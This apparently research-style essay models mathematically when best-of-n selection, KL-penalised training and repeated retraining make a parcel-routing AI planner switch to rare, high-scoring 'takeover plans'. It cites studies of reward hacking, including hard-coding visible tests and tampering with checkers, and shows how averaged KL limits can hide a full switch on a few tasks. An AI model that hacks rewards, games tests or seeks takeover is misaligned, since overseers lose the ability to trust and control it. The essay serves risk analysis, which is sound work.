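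Measurements of reward models suggest that unequal spreads are common. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. In about 71% of the cases they tabulate, correct answers had the higher mean and incorrect answers the wider spread. Normal curves fit the scores only roughly. For one of the reward models, incorrect answers' scores passed a statistical test of fit to a normal curve in 20% of cases, and to a skewed normal curve in 55%. The switch points in the table are therefore only illustrations, because small changes in the shape of a tail can move them by orders of magnitude.

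### Noise in the scores

A real scoring program makes errors. Suppose it adds independent, normally distributed noise to every plan's score, with a standard deviation τ times the spread within each class. Both classes become wider, and the gap measured in standard deviations shrinks from δ to

δ / √(1 + τ²).

If the noise is as large as the spread, a gap of 3 shrinks to 2.1, and the switch point moves from 72,000 to about 7 million. The noise also makes selection less useful. With 1,000 candidates, the expected noise-free score of the winner among ordinary plans falls by 29%, from 3.24 to 2.29 standard deviations above the mean. Noise of this kind delays the switch but never cancels it, because the scores stay normally distributed and takeover plans keep their higher mean.

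The result reverses if the program is noisier on takeover plans, which is plausible because it would have had few examples of them. Suppose takeover plans average two standard deviations higher, and noise doubles the spread of their scores but not of other plans' scores. The switch point then falls from 22 million to about 53,000. The average score of a takeover plan has not changed, but selection picks the ones whose scores are most overstated. Khattar and colleagues found that larger n also increasingly favoured movements with over-optimistic scores in their simulated robot.

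Gui and colleagues tested the effect of uneven noise in simulations with up to 512 candidates. More candidates helped in all six settings when noise was largest for the outputs with the highest true value. When noise was largest for those with the lowest, the winner's true value rose and then fell in four of six settings, and in the worst setting it ended below that of a random pick. In one failing setting, the score still ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time.

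### Heavy-tailed error

Heavy-tailed noise, in which the chance of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential, can cancel the switch. Suppose the scores in both classes follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, with takeover plans shifted up by 3 units. Tail odds rise to 23 times the base rate at a score of about 3.8 and then fall back towards the base rate, because an advantage of 3 units is small compared with the errors that produce extreme scores. The chance of executing a takeover plan never exceeds 0.23%, and with enough candidates it returns to 1 in 10,000.

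The errors then determine which plan wins. This protects the company from takeover plans only by making selection useless, because the best ordinary plans lose their advantage too.

If only the rare class has a heavy tail, selection eventually switches to it as n grows. *Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity* (2021) derives the limiting distribution of the maximum when most draws have a light tail and a small share ε have a power-law tail. For any fixed ε, the heavy-tailed component alone determines that limit. If ordinary scores are normal and takeover scores follow the same t-distribution as before, centred on the same mean, the switch point is about 800,000 candidates. The chance of selecting a takeover plan rises from 10% to 90% over a fairly narrow range, from about 100,000 candidates to about 3 million. The best ordinary score grows so slowly with n that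 the share of takeover plans able to beat it hardly changes, so the curve looks much like the one for full separation with a lower base rate.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, brought the distinction between light and heavy tails into the study of reward models. They write the score as the sum of true value and error, assume the two are independent, and consider a system that accepts only outputs scoring above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of the base policy. This happens because an extreme score is then most likely due to a single huge error, whatever the output's true value. If the error's tail is light enough, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided true value has no upper bound.

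The reassuring half of this result holds only if error is independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value follows a standard normal distribution and only outputs within one standard deviation of the average have any error. That error is normal and averages zero, but the highest scores still go to mediocre outputs because only they can have a large positive error.

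Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models on 30,000 random strings of text fragments and 16,000 outputs from a chat model, and also searched for inputs with exceptionally high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. Light tails don't explain Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that optimising against a reward model eventually lowers true reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true value are not independent in practice.

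Gui and colleagues later extended the theory to best-of-n. They prove that, when true values have an upper limit and errors are independent, the winner's true value approaches the maximum as n grows if the errors are normal, levels off if they have exponential tails, and returns to the base policy's average if they have heavy tails. Even a small share of heavy-tailed errors eventually causes this return to the average, though a smaller share delays it. In their simulations, t-distributed errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom produced a decline within 512 candidates. Errors with 30 degrees of freedom did not, because the predicted decline lay beyond that range.

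*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) is more reassuring about tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−s^θ) for some positive θ. The winner's score then grows no faster than a power of ln n, from which the paper concludes that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. But this bound limits the score, not the error in it. Tails that fall like exp(−s^θ) with θ below 1 are still heavier than exponential, so under Gui and colleagues' theorem the winner's true value still returns to the average.

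The parcel planner's score cannot exceed 100%, and bounded scores need separate treatment. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and uses "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score near the maximum, which is a different property from the one Kwa and colleagues studied. The paper finds that best-of-n works well when high scores are rare and that more cautious selection is better when they are common.

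Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward function would prevent catastrophic Goodhart in training with a KL penalty. Squeezing a heavy-tailed score into the range from 0 to 100% does not prevent it under best-of-n, because the ranking, and therefore the selected plan, stays the same.

The overall distribution of scores also does not show which class dominates the top. A light-tailed distribution can hide a rare class whose scores are slightly more spread out than those of the common class. Conversely, Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-n can keep improving when scores are heavy-tailed overall, provided the correct answers supply the tail. Gui and colleagues found that, on real reward models, checking whether the top-scoring answers were correct was a good guide to where selection would fail, while the spread of the top scores was a poor one. The parcel company could similarly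 count how many of its highest-scoring plans are takeovers.

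## Penalised training and repeated rounds of selection

Best-of-n selection leaves the planner unchanged and requires n plans for every decision. The parcel company could instead train the planner on the scores, so that a single draw is a high-scoring plan. Each update then changes the base policy, so the share of takeover plans can compound over successive updates.

### The exponential tilt

A common training objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. The coefficient β is the price of moving away from the base policy. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, and Beirami and colleagues both give the policy that maximises this objective:

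new probability of a plan ∝ base probability × exp(score/β).

Statisticians call this reweighting an exponential tilt. A large β keeps the planner close to its base policy, while a β near zero puts almost all probability on the highest-scoring plans.

Suppose that all ordinary plans have the same score and every takeover plan scores Δ points higher. The tilt multiplies the odds of a takeover plan by exp(Δ/β). If p is the share of takeover plans after training, the log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) are

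ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(ε/(1 − ε)) + Δ/β.

Plotted against 1/β, p is therefore a logistic curve, symmetrical and steepest at 50%, unlike the lopsided curve of best-of-n. Its midpoint is at 1/β = ln((1 − ε)/ε)/Δ, or 9.21/Δ for the parcel planner. With a gap of 6 points, takeover plans reach 10% at β = 0.86 points, 50% at 0.65 and 90% at 0.53, so cutting β by less than 40% raises their share from 10% to 90%. Rarity matters much less than in best-of-n. Making takeover plans ten times rarer would raise the midpoint value of 1/β by only a quarter, but it would make the best-of-n switch point ten times higher.

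The same formula holds when scores overlap, provided both classes have normally distributed scores with equal spread. Averaging exp(score/β) then gives both classes the same extra factor, which cancels from the odds. With a gap of 6 points and a spread of 2 points, the best-of-n switch moved from about 7,000 candidates to 72,000, but the midpoint under penalised training stays at β = 0.65. If takeover plans have 0.7 times the spread of ordinary ones, their share peaks at about 40%, near β = 0.34, and falls as β shrinks further.

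The tilt depends on the size of the scores as well as their ranking, while best-of-n depends only on the ranking. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and a scoring rule that shrank the 6-point gap to 1 point would delay the switch without changing any plan's rank. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is itself a tilt, but of a different score. For long plans that almost never repeat, this score is the logarithm of U, the share of base-policy draws whose original score is no higher than the plan's, and β is 1/(n − 1).

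The tilt exists only if the average of exp(score/β) is finite, and that average is infinite for heavy-tailed scores without an upper limit. The parcel score cannot exceed 100%, so its tilt always exists. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the danger of heavy-tailed scores with an AI that can adjust the true quality of its answers, how often it hacks its reward, and how extreme each hack is. To gain reward without increasing its KL divergence, the AI makes its hacks more extreme and either hacks less often or gives worse answers. Once the average reward is large, giving worse answers loses less reward than hacking less often.

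### What a KL limit permits

A developer can also cap the KL divergence directly. The cheapest way to raise the share of takeover plans from ε to q is to leave the mix of plans within each class unchanged, which costs

q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) nats.

| Share of takeover plans (q), starting from 0.01% | Minimum KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.036 |
| 10% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 3.9 |
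| 90% | 8.0 |
| 100% | 9.2 |

The first hundredfold increase in the share of takeover plans adds almost nothing to the divergence, as an earlier example showed, and the second adds nearly all of it. A limit of 1 nat permits a share of about 15%, while a complete switch requires ln(1/ε). Beirami and colleagues derive the same divergence for a method called rewind-and-repeat, which draws plans until one reaches a set score. If a single draw reaches that score with probability w, the divergence is ln(1/w) and the average number of draws is 1/w. Under full separation, only takeover plans reach a required score of 97%, so the company would execute one every time, after 10,000 draws on average.

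Developers usually average the divergence over many tasks, so a planner can switch completely on a few of them and stay within the limit. An average limit of 0.1 nats over 100 tasks allows 10 nats in total. The planner can therefore switch entirely to takeover plans on one task, a divergence of 9.2 nats, if it stays at its base policy on the other 99.

Equal divergence doesn't mean equal risk. For long written plans, best-of-10 has a divergence of about 1.40 nats and executes a takeover plan in 0.1% of decisions. A trained planner with the same divergence could write takeover plans 21% of the time if all of its divergence came from favouring them. The rate is lower for best-of-n because most of its divergence comes from favouring better plans within each class.

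Comparisons of this kind often use the upper bound introduced earlier, ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues prove that once n times the top output's probability is large, the gap between this bound and the true divergence grows at least as fast as the logarithm of that product, and so without limit. But if no output has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ.

One of their examples has five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is also the parcel planner's base rate, and the other four share the rest equally. The true divergence levels off at about 1.4 nats by n = 20, because best-of-n by then almost always selects the best of the four common outputs. It then climbs to 1.8 nats at 1,000 candidates, 5.7 at 10,000 and 9.2 at 100,000, as best-of-n selects the rare output more often. The formula gives 5.9, 8.2 and 10.5 nats for the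 same numbers of candidates, with no plateau before the switch. A company that calculated its divergence from the formula could not tell from the result that the planner had changed class.

### Rounds of selection compound

Training can also copy best-of-n directly. The company could sample ten plans, keep the best, repeat this many times and retrain the planner to reproduce the winners. If the retraining is perfect, one draw from the new planner has the same distribution as best-of-10 from the old one. Running best-of-10 on the new planner is then the same as running best-of-100 on the original, because each of the ten candidates is already the best of ten. After k rounds of selection and perfect retraining with n candidates each, a single draw from the latest planner matches best-of-n^k from the original.

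Under full separation, successive rounds of ten candidates raise the share of takeover plans from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1.0%, 9.5% and then 63%. Four rounds therefore pass the switch point of 6,931 candidates, although no batch contains more than ten. A fifth round raises the share to 99.995%. With only two candidates per round, takeover plans become the majority in round 13, equivalent to 8,192 candidates.

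Compounding weakens the earlier guarantee that at most 0.1% of decisions lead to a takeover plan if the company samples no more than ten candidates. That guarantee assumes a base rate of 1 in 10,000. After three rounds of retraining, the base rate is 9.5%, and best-of-10 selects a takeover plan 63% of the time. A limit on how far each round may move the planner has the same weakness if the company measures movement from the previous round. For long plans, each round of best-of-10 produces a planner that diverges by about 1.40 nats from the previous one, but after four rounds the divergence from the original is 8.2 nats.

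Each round multiplies the effective number of candidates, so the share of takeover plans follows an S-shaped curve as the number of rounds grows, just as it does in best-of-n when plotted against the logarithm of n. The share rises from 10% to 90% in 1.3 rounds with ten candidates each, or 4.5 rounds with two. If a company retrained its planner every month with ten candidates, takeover plans would go from about a tenth of the planner's output to nearly two thirds in one month.

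Sessa and colleagues base their training method, BOND, on this identity. BOND repeatedly trains a model to imitate best-of-n, with a small n, applied to a copy of the model that they update during training. They prefer this to a single large n partly because best-of-n sampling requires too much computation when n is large, and partly because too large an n leads to overoptimising the reward.

Imperfect copying can slow the compounding or stop it. If the company retrained on only 100 winners in the first round, there would be a 90% chance that none of them was a takeover plan, and a planner that only memorised them would then produce no takeover plans. Errors in ranking matter too. In a summarisation experiment, Sessa and colleagues estimated each output's rank by comparing it with 16 others. A plan at the 99th percentile would beat or equal all 16 in 85% of such comparisons, and would then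 look as good as a takeover plan at the very top.

How training measures the mismatch between the model and the winners also matters. BOND combines two versions of KL divergence. The forward version is infinite if the model gives no probability to something the winners contain. The backward version would increase by only about 0.001 nats if the model dropped a class that makes up 0.1% of the winners. Training on the backward version alone could therefore eliminate takeover plans early with almost no penalty.

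### Two learning rules

The exponential tilt describes the end point of penalised training but not how long training takes to get there. To study the speed, suppose the planner has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each of the two classes, and chooses a class with probability proportional to e raised to its logit. The log odds are then the difference between the two logits. Training changes the logits to raise the average score, for now without a KL penalty.

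One option is to multiply each class's probability by the exponential of its score and rescale, over and over. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that, for a policy of this form, this multiplicative rule is equivalent to the natural policy gradient, a training method that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities. Every unit of training time adds Δ to the log odds. Training for a time t therefore gives the same policy as an exponential tilt with β = 1/t, and takeover plans reach 50% at

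t = ln((1 − ε)/ε)/Δ,

or 9.2/Δ for the parcel planner. Making them ten times rarer adds only 2.3/Δ to the wait.

The plain softmax policy gradient instead moves the logits in the direction that increases the average score fastest. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the speed of each logit as the option's probability times its advantage, meaning its score minus the current average. A takeover plan has an advantage of (1 − p)Δ, and an ordinary plan has one of −pΔ. The logits therefore move in opposite directions at speed Δp(1 − p), and the log odds rise at

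2Δp(1 − p).

While takeover plans are rare, this speed is close to 2Δε, because the planner seldom draws one and so has few chances to reinforce it. Solving the equation shows that takeover plans reach 50% after about (1/ε + 2 ln(1/ε))/(2Δ). The first term dominates, so the planner spends roughly 1/(2Δε) on a plateau where takeover plans stay rare. For the parcel company, the wait is about 5,009/Δ, more than 500 times as long as under the multiplicative rule.

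Progress during the plateau is almost invisible. The share of takeover plans takes half of the wait to double from 0.01% to 0.02%, and 99% of the wait has passed when it reaches 1%. The rise from 10% to 90% then takes only 13/Δ. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), language models of different sizes and families that learned to solve programming tasks also went through a long phase with little signal followed by an abrupt rise, though the cause may be different.

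### Methods between the two

Popular training methods lie between these two rules or close to one of them. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that, when rewards are pass or fail, several methods increase different functions of the pass probability. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient. Rejection sampling trains the model on the answers that passed. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of answers to each prompt and divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

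The table applies their result to a planner whose takeover plans always pass and whose ordinary plans always fail. Like *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), it uses a single logit for the log odds, which makes plain gradient training half as fast as with two logits.

| Method | Function it increases | Time to 50%, at ε = 1 in 10,000 | Time to 50%, at ε = 1 in 100,000 | Time from 10% to 90% |
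|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 10,000 | 100,000 | 27 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 200 | 632 | 11 |
| Rejection sampling | ln p | 10.2 | 12.5 | 13 |
| GRPO, dividing by the variance instead | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 9.2 | 11.5 | 4.4 |

Under GRPO, the plateau grows with 1/√ε instead of 1/ε. This follows from an exact solution by Rad and colleagues. The last method has the same log odds as the multiplicative rule.

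These figures assume an unlimited number of samples per update. With 64 samples, most groups contain no example of a class much rarer than 1 in 64, so they can't reinforce it. Davis and Recht's formulas for finite groups imply that GRPO is then only about 8 (√63) times as fast as REINFORCE, and rejection sampling 64 times as fast. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the wait is roughly 1,300 for GRPO and 160 for rejection sampling, and both grow about tenfold when the class becomes ten times rarer. The plateau therefore returns in every method that learns from a limited number of samples, if the class is rare enough.

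With more than two classes, the plain gradient can be slower still. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three options that score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, training first moves towards the second-best option and needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape it. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy is close to the best option after 100 iterations. A planner with good and bad ordinary plans could get stuck on the good ones in the same way, since takeover plans would score only slightly higher.

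Mei and Osband analyse a method from Osband's earlier work that gives less weight to rare samples with below-average scores. For a limiting version that ignores all below-average samples, they prove that the time to escape such a trap grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio, as long as the policy stays near the trap. Methods like this are meant to help models find rare good answers, but they would also shorten the wait for high-scoring takeover plans.

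Without a KL penalty, the final result depends only on the sign of the score gap. Ideal training eventually makes takeover plans universal if they score even slightly higher on average, and eliminates them if they score lower. Rad and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter language model that learned to write Python programs, with artificial errors in the pass/fail rewards. Accuracy rose when correct programs were more likely than incorrect ones to receive a reward, and fell when they were less likely. Smaller differences changed the speed but not the direction. A KL penalty turns this all-or-nothing outcome into the smooth logistic curve in Δ/β.

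### How well the class model describes real training

The calculations so far treat training as a change in the proportions of fixed classes. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model for which this is approximately true. They trained it to respond half of the time as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and half of the time as "Bob", who does the opposite. The questions under the two labels were identical. After reinforcement learning on label A alone, the model almost always responded as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B. Training changed how often the model expressed each behaviour but left the behaviours themselves much the same. However, the researchers created this mixture deliberately, and neither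 behaviour was rare.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes 325 training runs in which models learned to solve programming problems in settings with a loophole, such as visible example tests whose answers a program could hard-code. Clear hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary mistakes that happened to pass the examples, but it eventually dominated. The team defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited the loophole.

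A higher initial rate of hacking did not always lead to an earlier onset. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem also affected when hacking began, and repeated runs with the same settings gave different results. This contradicts a model in which the base rate and the score gap alone determine the takeover time. However, more answers per problem could make onset earlier, as the finite-group calculation predicts.

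Deng and colleagues also built a simulator in which reinforcement on one problem can change behaviour on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict the median onset in eight training set-ups for a larger one. Its error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. A simple simulation of how behaviour shares change can therefore predict onset well, but it needs to include the links between problems.

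Such links can shorten a plateau. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as it learns reasoning problems of different lengths. If the lengths increase in small steps, progress on shorter problems makes the next ones learnable, and the model improves steadily. Large jumps in length produce long plateaus followed by abrupt gains. A planner that also wrote mild takeover plans, such as renting a tenth of the city's spare vans, might learn the extreme ones sooner for a similar reason.

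### Why training cannot reinforce a class it never samples

Both learning rules multiply the existing share of a class, so a share of exactly zero stays at zero. Rad and colleagues note that a share can never leave zero under their equation. Davis and Recht similarly note that training on correct answers cannot make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce one.

In practice, the share may be positive but too small for a training run to sample any examples. The multiplicative rule assumes that the score of every class is known, so under the rule even an unsampled class grows, but a training run scores only the plans it samples. Deng and colleagues' runs sampled about 59,000 answers each on average. At a constant base rate of 1 in 10,000, a run of that size would sample about six takeover plans, and the chance of sampling none would be less than 0.3%. At 1 in a million, about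 94% of runs would sample none.

A class of plans can also become rarer when it isn't sampled. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) derives the chance that an update changes the model without having sampled a particular rare kind of correct answer. Under GRPO, a group whose rewards are all equal doesn't change the model, so the group must contain both passes and failures. If half of all plans pass, including every takeover plan, then 99% of updates with eight plans per group change the planner without sampling a takeover plan. These updates mostly reinforce ordinary plans that passed. Since probabilities must add up to one, takeover plans can become rarer even though they pass more often than the average ordinary plan.

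Plyusov and colleagues simulated this effect with 128,000 options, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of the correct options rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a few of them, and most of the others became less likely. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if two behaviours share the highest average reward, the plain gradient keeps increasing the ratio of the more common one's probability to the rarer one's, even when the gradient is exact.

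Earlier training can supply the missing examples. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the test that checked their solution. Cheating in about 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples was enough for later reinforcement learning to amplify it until measured reward rose while true performance collapsed. Examples can also come from other tasks. Deng and colleagues' simulator identified the programming problems on which reinforcing a hack most increased hacking elsewhere, so a planner that never sampled a takeover plan for parcel delivery could still learn to write one by training on a different task.

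## Why the same switch can look sudden or gradual

Under full separation, the chance of executing a takeover plan rises from 10% to 90% as n grows 22-fold, whatever the base rate. How long this takes depends on how fast the company raises n. It takes 4.5 years if n doubles every year, and 1.3 years if n grows tenfold every year.

Suppose the company tests its planner once a year, and one test falls exactly at the switch point. If n grows tenfold a year, takeover plans would win 6.7% of decisions in the test before, 50% in that test and 99.9% in the test after. If n doubles each year, they would win 29%, 50% and 75%.

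### Growth in the base rate

The base rate ε can also change, because a more capable planner may think of takeover plans more often. Under full separation, the chance of selecting a takeover plan depends only on the product nε. If n and ε both double every year, nε quadruples each year, and the climb takes half as long as it would if only n doubled. If n doubled every year while safety training halved ε, the chance would stay the same.

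| Change each year | Yearly growth in nε | Time from 10% to 90% | Time from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| n doubles | 2-fold | 4.5 years | 6.1 years |
| n and ε both double | 4-fold | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |
| n grows tenfold | 10-fold | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
| n and ε both grow tenfold | 100-fold | 8 months | 11 months |

Large increases in ε are plausible. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted curves to the mathematics results mentioned earlier, for the Pythia family of models. The fits imply that a single attempt succeeds about 0.03% of the time for the smallest model and 1.6% for the largest, a 50-fold difference. These rates are for correct answers rather than takeover plans, but they show how much more often a stronger model can produce an output that a weaker one almost never produces.

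When scores overlap, raising n no longer has the same effect as raising ε. With a gap of three standard deviations between the classes, n has to grow 230-fold to take the chance of a takeover plan from 10% to 90%, which takes almost eight years if n doubles every year. If the company instead keeps n at 72,000, the same change happens as ε rises from about 1.4 in 100,000 to 4 in 10,000, a 28-fold increase that takes less than five years of yearly doubling. The increase is smaller because a higher ε adds only takeover plans, while extra candidates also include strong ordinary plans. A better planner can therefore cause a fairly quick switch even when larger batches would cause a slow one.

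The most abrupt change would come from a jump in ε when n is already large. Suppose the company samples 100,000 plans per decision, but the planner has no information about the traffic system or the vans for rent, so it never writes a takeover plan. If an update adds this information and raises ε to 1 in 10,000, the chance of executing a takeover plan goes from zero to 99.995% between one decision and the next.

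### The first takeover plan and the usual one

People may also disagree about when the switch happened because some look for the first takeover plan the company executes anywhere, while others look for the point at which takeover plans become the usual choice in each decision.

Suppose the company makes m decisions a year with n candidates each. Under full separation, the probability that it executes at least one takeover plan that year is 1 − (1 − ε)^(mn), the same as for a single selection from mn candidates. While n is far below 1/ε, the expected number of takeover plans is close to mnε. So the first takeover plan tends to appear when mnε is around 1, but takeover plans become the usual choice only when nε is around 1.

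With 250 cities and a new plan for each city every quarter, the company makes 1,000 decisions a year (m = 1,000). It should expect to select one takeover plan a year at 10 candidates per decision, 10 a year at 100 candidates, 95 at 1,000 and 632 at 10,000. Takeover plans become the majority at 6,931 candidates, almost 700 times the 10 at which the company should expect one a year. Growing from 10 candidates to 6,931 takes 9.4 years if the number doubles every year, or 2.8 years if it grows tenfold every year. A reporter who dated the change from the first incident would therefore put it years earlier than an auditor who waited for a majority.

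Overlapping scores lengthen this interval. With a gap of three standard deviations, the company should expect its first takeover plan of the year at about 11 candidates. That is hardly later than with full separation, because the best of 10 ordinary plans seldom beats a takeover plan. But takeover plans don't become the usual choice until 72,000 candidates, which takes another 12.7 years if the number of candidates doubles every year.

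The number of decisions matters at least as much. A company that makes four decisions a year should expect one takeover plan a year when it chooses from about 2,900 candidates per decision, and the switch point is only 2.4 times higher. If n grows tenfold a year, the company reaches the switch point less than five months later, so it might see no takeover plans for years and then see almost nothing but takeover plans. A company that makes a million decisions a year would execute about 100 takeover plans a year even with no selection. It would have plenty of early cases to learn from if someone recognised them as more than isolated oddities.

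### Variation between tasks

So far every decision has had the same base rate. In practice, a planner might write takeover plans often for some tasks and almost never for others. Suppose the base rate ε ranges from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million, with log₁₀ ε spread evenly across tasks. Each task switches at about 0.69/ε candidates, so between 69 candidates and 69 million, every tenfold rise in n takes another sixth of the tasks past their switch points.

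| Candidates (n) | Chance of a takeover plan on one task with ε = 1 in 100,000 | Average chance over the varied tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 38% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 54% |
| 1 million | 99.995% | 71% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 87% |

The average chance of selecting a takeover plan rises almost linearly with the logarithm of n. It goes from 10% to 90% over a 77,000-fold increase in n, which takes about 16 years if n doubles every year. For each individual task, the same rise takes only a 22-fold increase. In the middle of the range, only about 22% of tasks have between a 10% and 90% chance of a takeover plan, and the rest have either nearly finished switching or barely begun. A manager responsible for one city could see a fairly quick change while the head office, looking at the average, sees a slow drift.

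Variation in base rates across tasks also makes the first takeover plan appear further ahead of the typical switch. The average base rate is about 1 in 1,400, while the median is 1 in 100,000. With two candidates for each of 1,000 decisions, the company should expect one or two takeover plans. About 90% of such plans would come from the sixth of tasks with the highest base rates. Half of the tasks need at least about 69,000 candidates to switch.

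### When the average follows a power law

As noted earlier, Schaeffer and colleagues found that failures fell exponentially on each mathematics problem but only as a power law on average. With k attempts per problem, the average follows the formula

−ln(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b).

Once the average is close to 100%, the left-hand side is nearly the share of failures, so failures decline as a power of k.

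They prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), where p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt and varies from problem to problem. The converse also holds, provided the density is reasonably smooth near zero and no problems have p exactly zero.

After k attempts, nearly all the remaining failures come from problems whose chance of success per attempt, p, is below roughly 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of such problems is proportional to k^(−b). An exponent b of 1 requires only a constant, non-zero density near zero, while an exponent below 1 means that problems are concentrated near zero. If every problem were equally hard, the average failure rate would fall exponentially with k, as it does for each individual problem.

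The evenly spread base rates in the table do not meet this condition, because none is below 1 in 100 million. Schaeffer and colleagues analyze this case and find that failures eventually fall exponentially. By then only the hardest tasks remain, and they all switch at about the same time.

For the Pythia models, the fitted exponent b ranged from 0.19 for the smallest to 0.37 for the largest. A smaller exponent makes the transition more gradual. Going from 10% to 90% on a single problem takes 22 times as many attempts, but for the average across problems the formula gives a factor of 22^(1/b). That factor is about 4,200 for the largest model. For the smallest it is about 8 million, which extends the transition far beyond the number of attempts anyone made. If takeover plans had base rates spread in the same way, a company that doubled n every year would need 12 years or more to go from 10%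 to 90%.

*DecompRL* (2026), a paper on generating code in modular parts, describes the same spread in terms of the number of attempts a random problem needs. If the average follows the power law, the logarithm of that number has a Gumbel distribution with a scale of 1/b. The paper suggests interpreting this as each problem having several kinds of difficulty, the greatest of which determines how many attempts it takes. *More Bang for the Buck* adds that when b is below 1, the average number of attempts needed for a random problem is infinite. Each problem has a finite average, but there are enough very hard problems to make the overall average diverge. For tasks spread like this, the average time to the first takeover plan would mean little, and the median would be a better summary.

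The hardest cases play the same role in a different model, a linear one that *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) solves exactly. Once training has made the model's systematic errors negligible, the rate at which failures decline with more attempts depends only on how the hardest cases are distributed.

A company's own tasks are less certain to have such a spread. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers choose problems of varied difficulty, and partly because researchers are more interested in striking patterns. Parcel plans for similar cities could have similar base rates, and the average across cities would then switch almost as quickly as the result for a single city.

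### Correlated samples

The calculations above assume that, for a given task, the n candidates are independent. The effect of dropping this assumption depends on how the candidates resemble each other.

Near-copies delay the switch but don't make it more gradual. Suppose the planner writes ten slight variants of every idea, all in the same class. A batch of n plans then contains only n/10 separate ideas, so the switch point rises from 6,931 candidates to about 69,000. The curve keeps its shape on a logarithmic axis, so if n grows tenfold a year, the switch comes one year later and is just as sudden.

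Statisticians measure this effect with the extremal index, a number θ between 0 and 1. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, explain that the highest of n dependent values behaves like the highest of nθ independent ones, and that 1/θ is the average size of a cluster of extreme values. In one of their examples, each value is the maximum of three neighbouring random numbers, so one large number produces three large values in a row and θ is one third. *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026) applies the index to financial data, where extreme values also cluster.

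Correlation between ordinary scores is a poor guide to θ. For example, each value in a sequence might be 0.8 times the previous one plus fresh noise. If the noise is normal, formulas from Buriticá and colleagues imply that θ is 1, so extreme values do not cluster in the limit. If the noise follows the heavy-tailed t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, θ is about 0.49 and extreme values come in clusters of two on average.

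Clustering can also weaken gradually towards the top of the distribution. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) considers 200 normal scores in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.6 within each group. These scores estimate the share above the 90th percentile about as precisely as 102 independent scores would, and the share above the 99th about as precisely as 130 would. These effective sample sizes measure the precision of an estimate, not the chance that a batch contains at least one takeover plan.

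Candidates can also be correlated because they share a hidden condition. The planner might settle on a general approach before writing a batch, and some approaches might lead to takeover plans much more often than others. If Θ is the base rate within a randomly chosen batch, the chance of executing a takeover plan under full separation is the average of 1 − (1 − Θ)^n over batches. This is the same calculation as for varied tasks, so the correlation flattens the curve in the same way. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this kind of correlation can only lower the chance that at least one draw succeeds, for a given average base rate.

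A small language model answered 500 mathematics problems 256 times each, in five separate sessions. A problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions, and the correlation due to such changes was about 0.0007. The correlation due to differences in difficulty between problems was about 0.4, and between 0.4 and 0.6 in data from other models. For a fixed prompt and fixed settings, treating draws as independent therefore looks like a good approximation.

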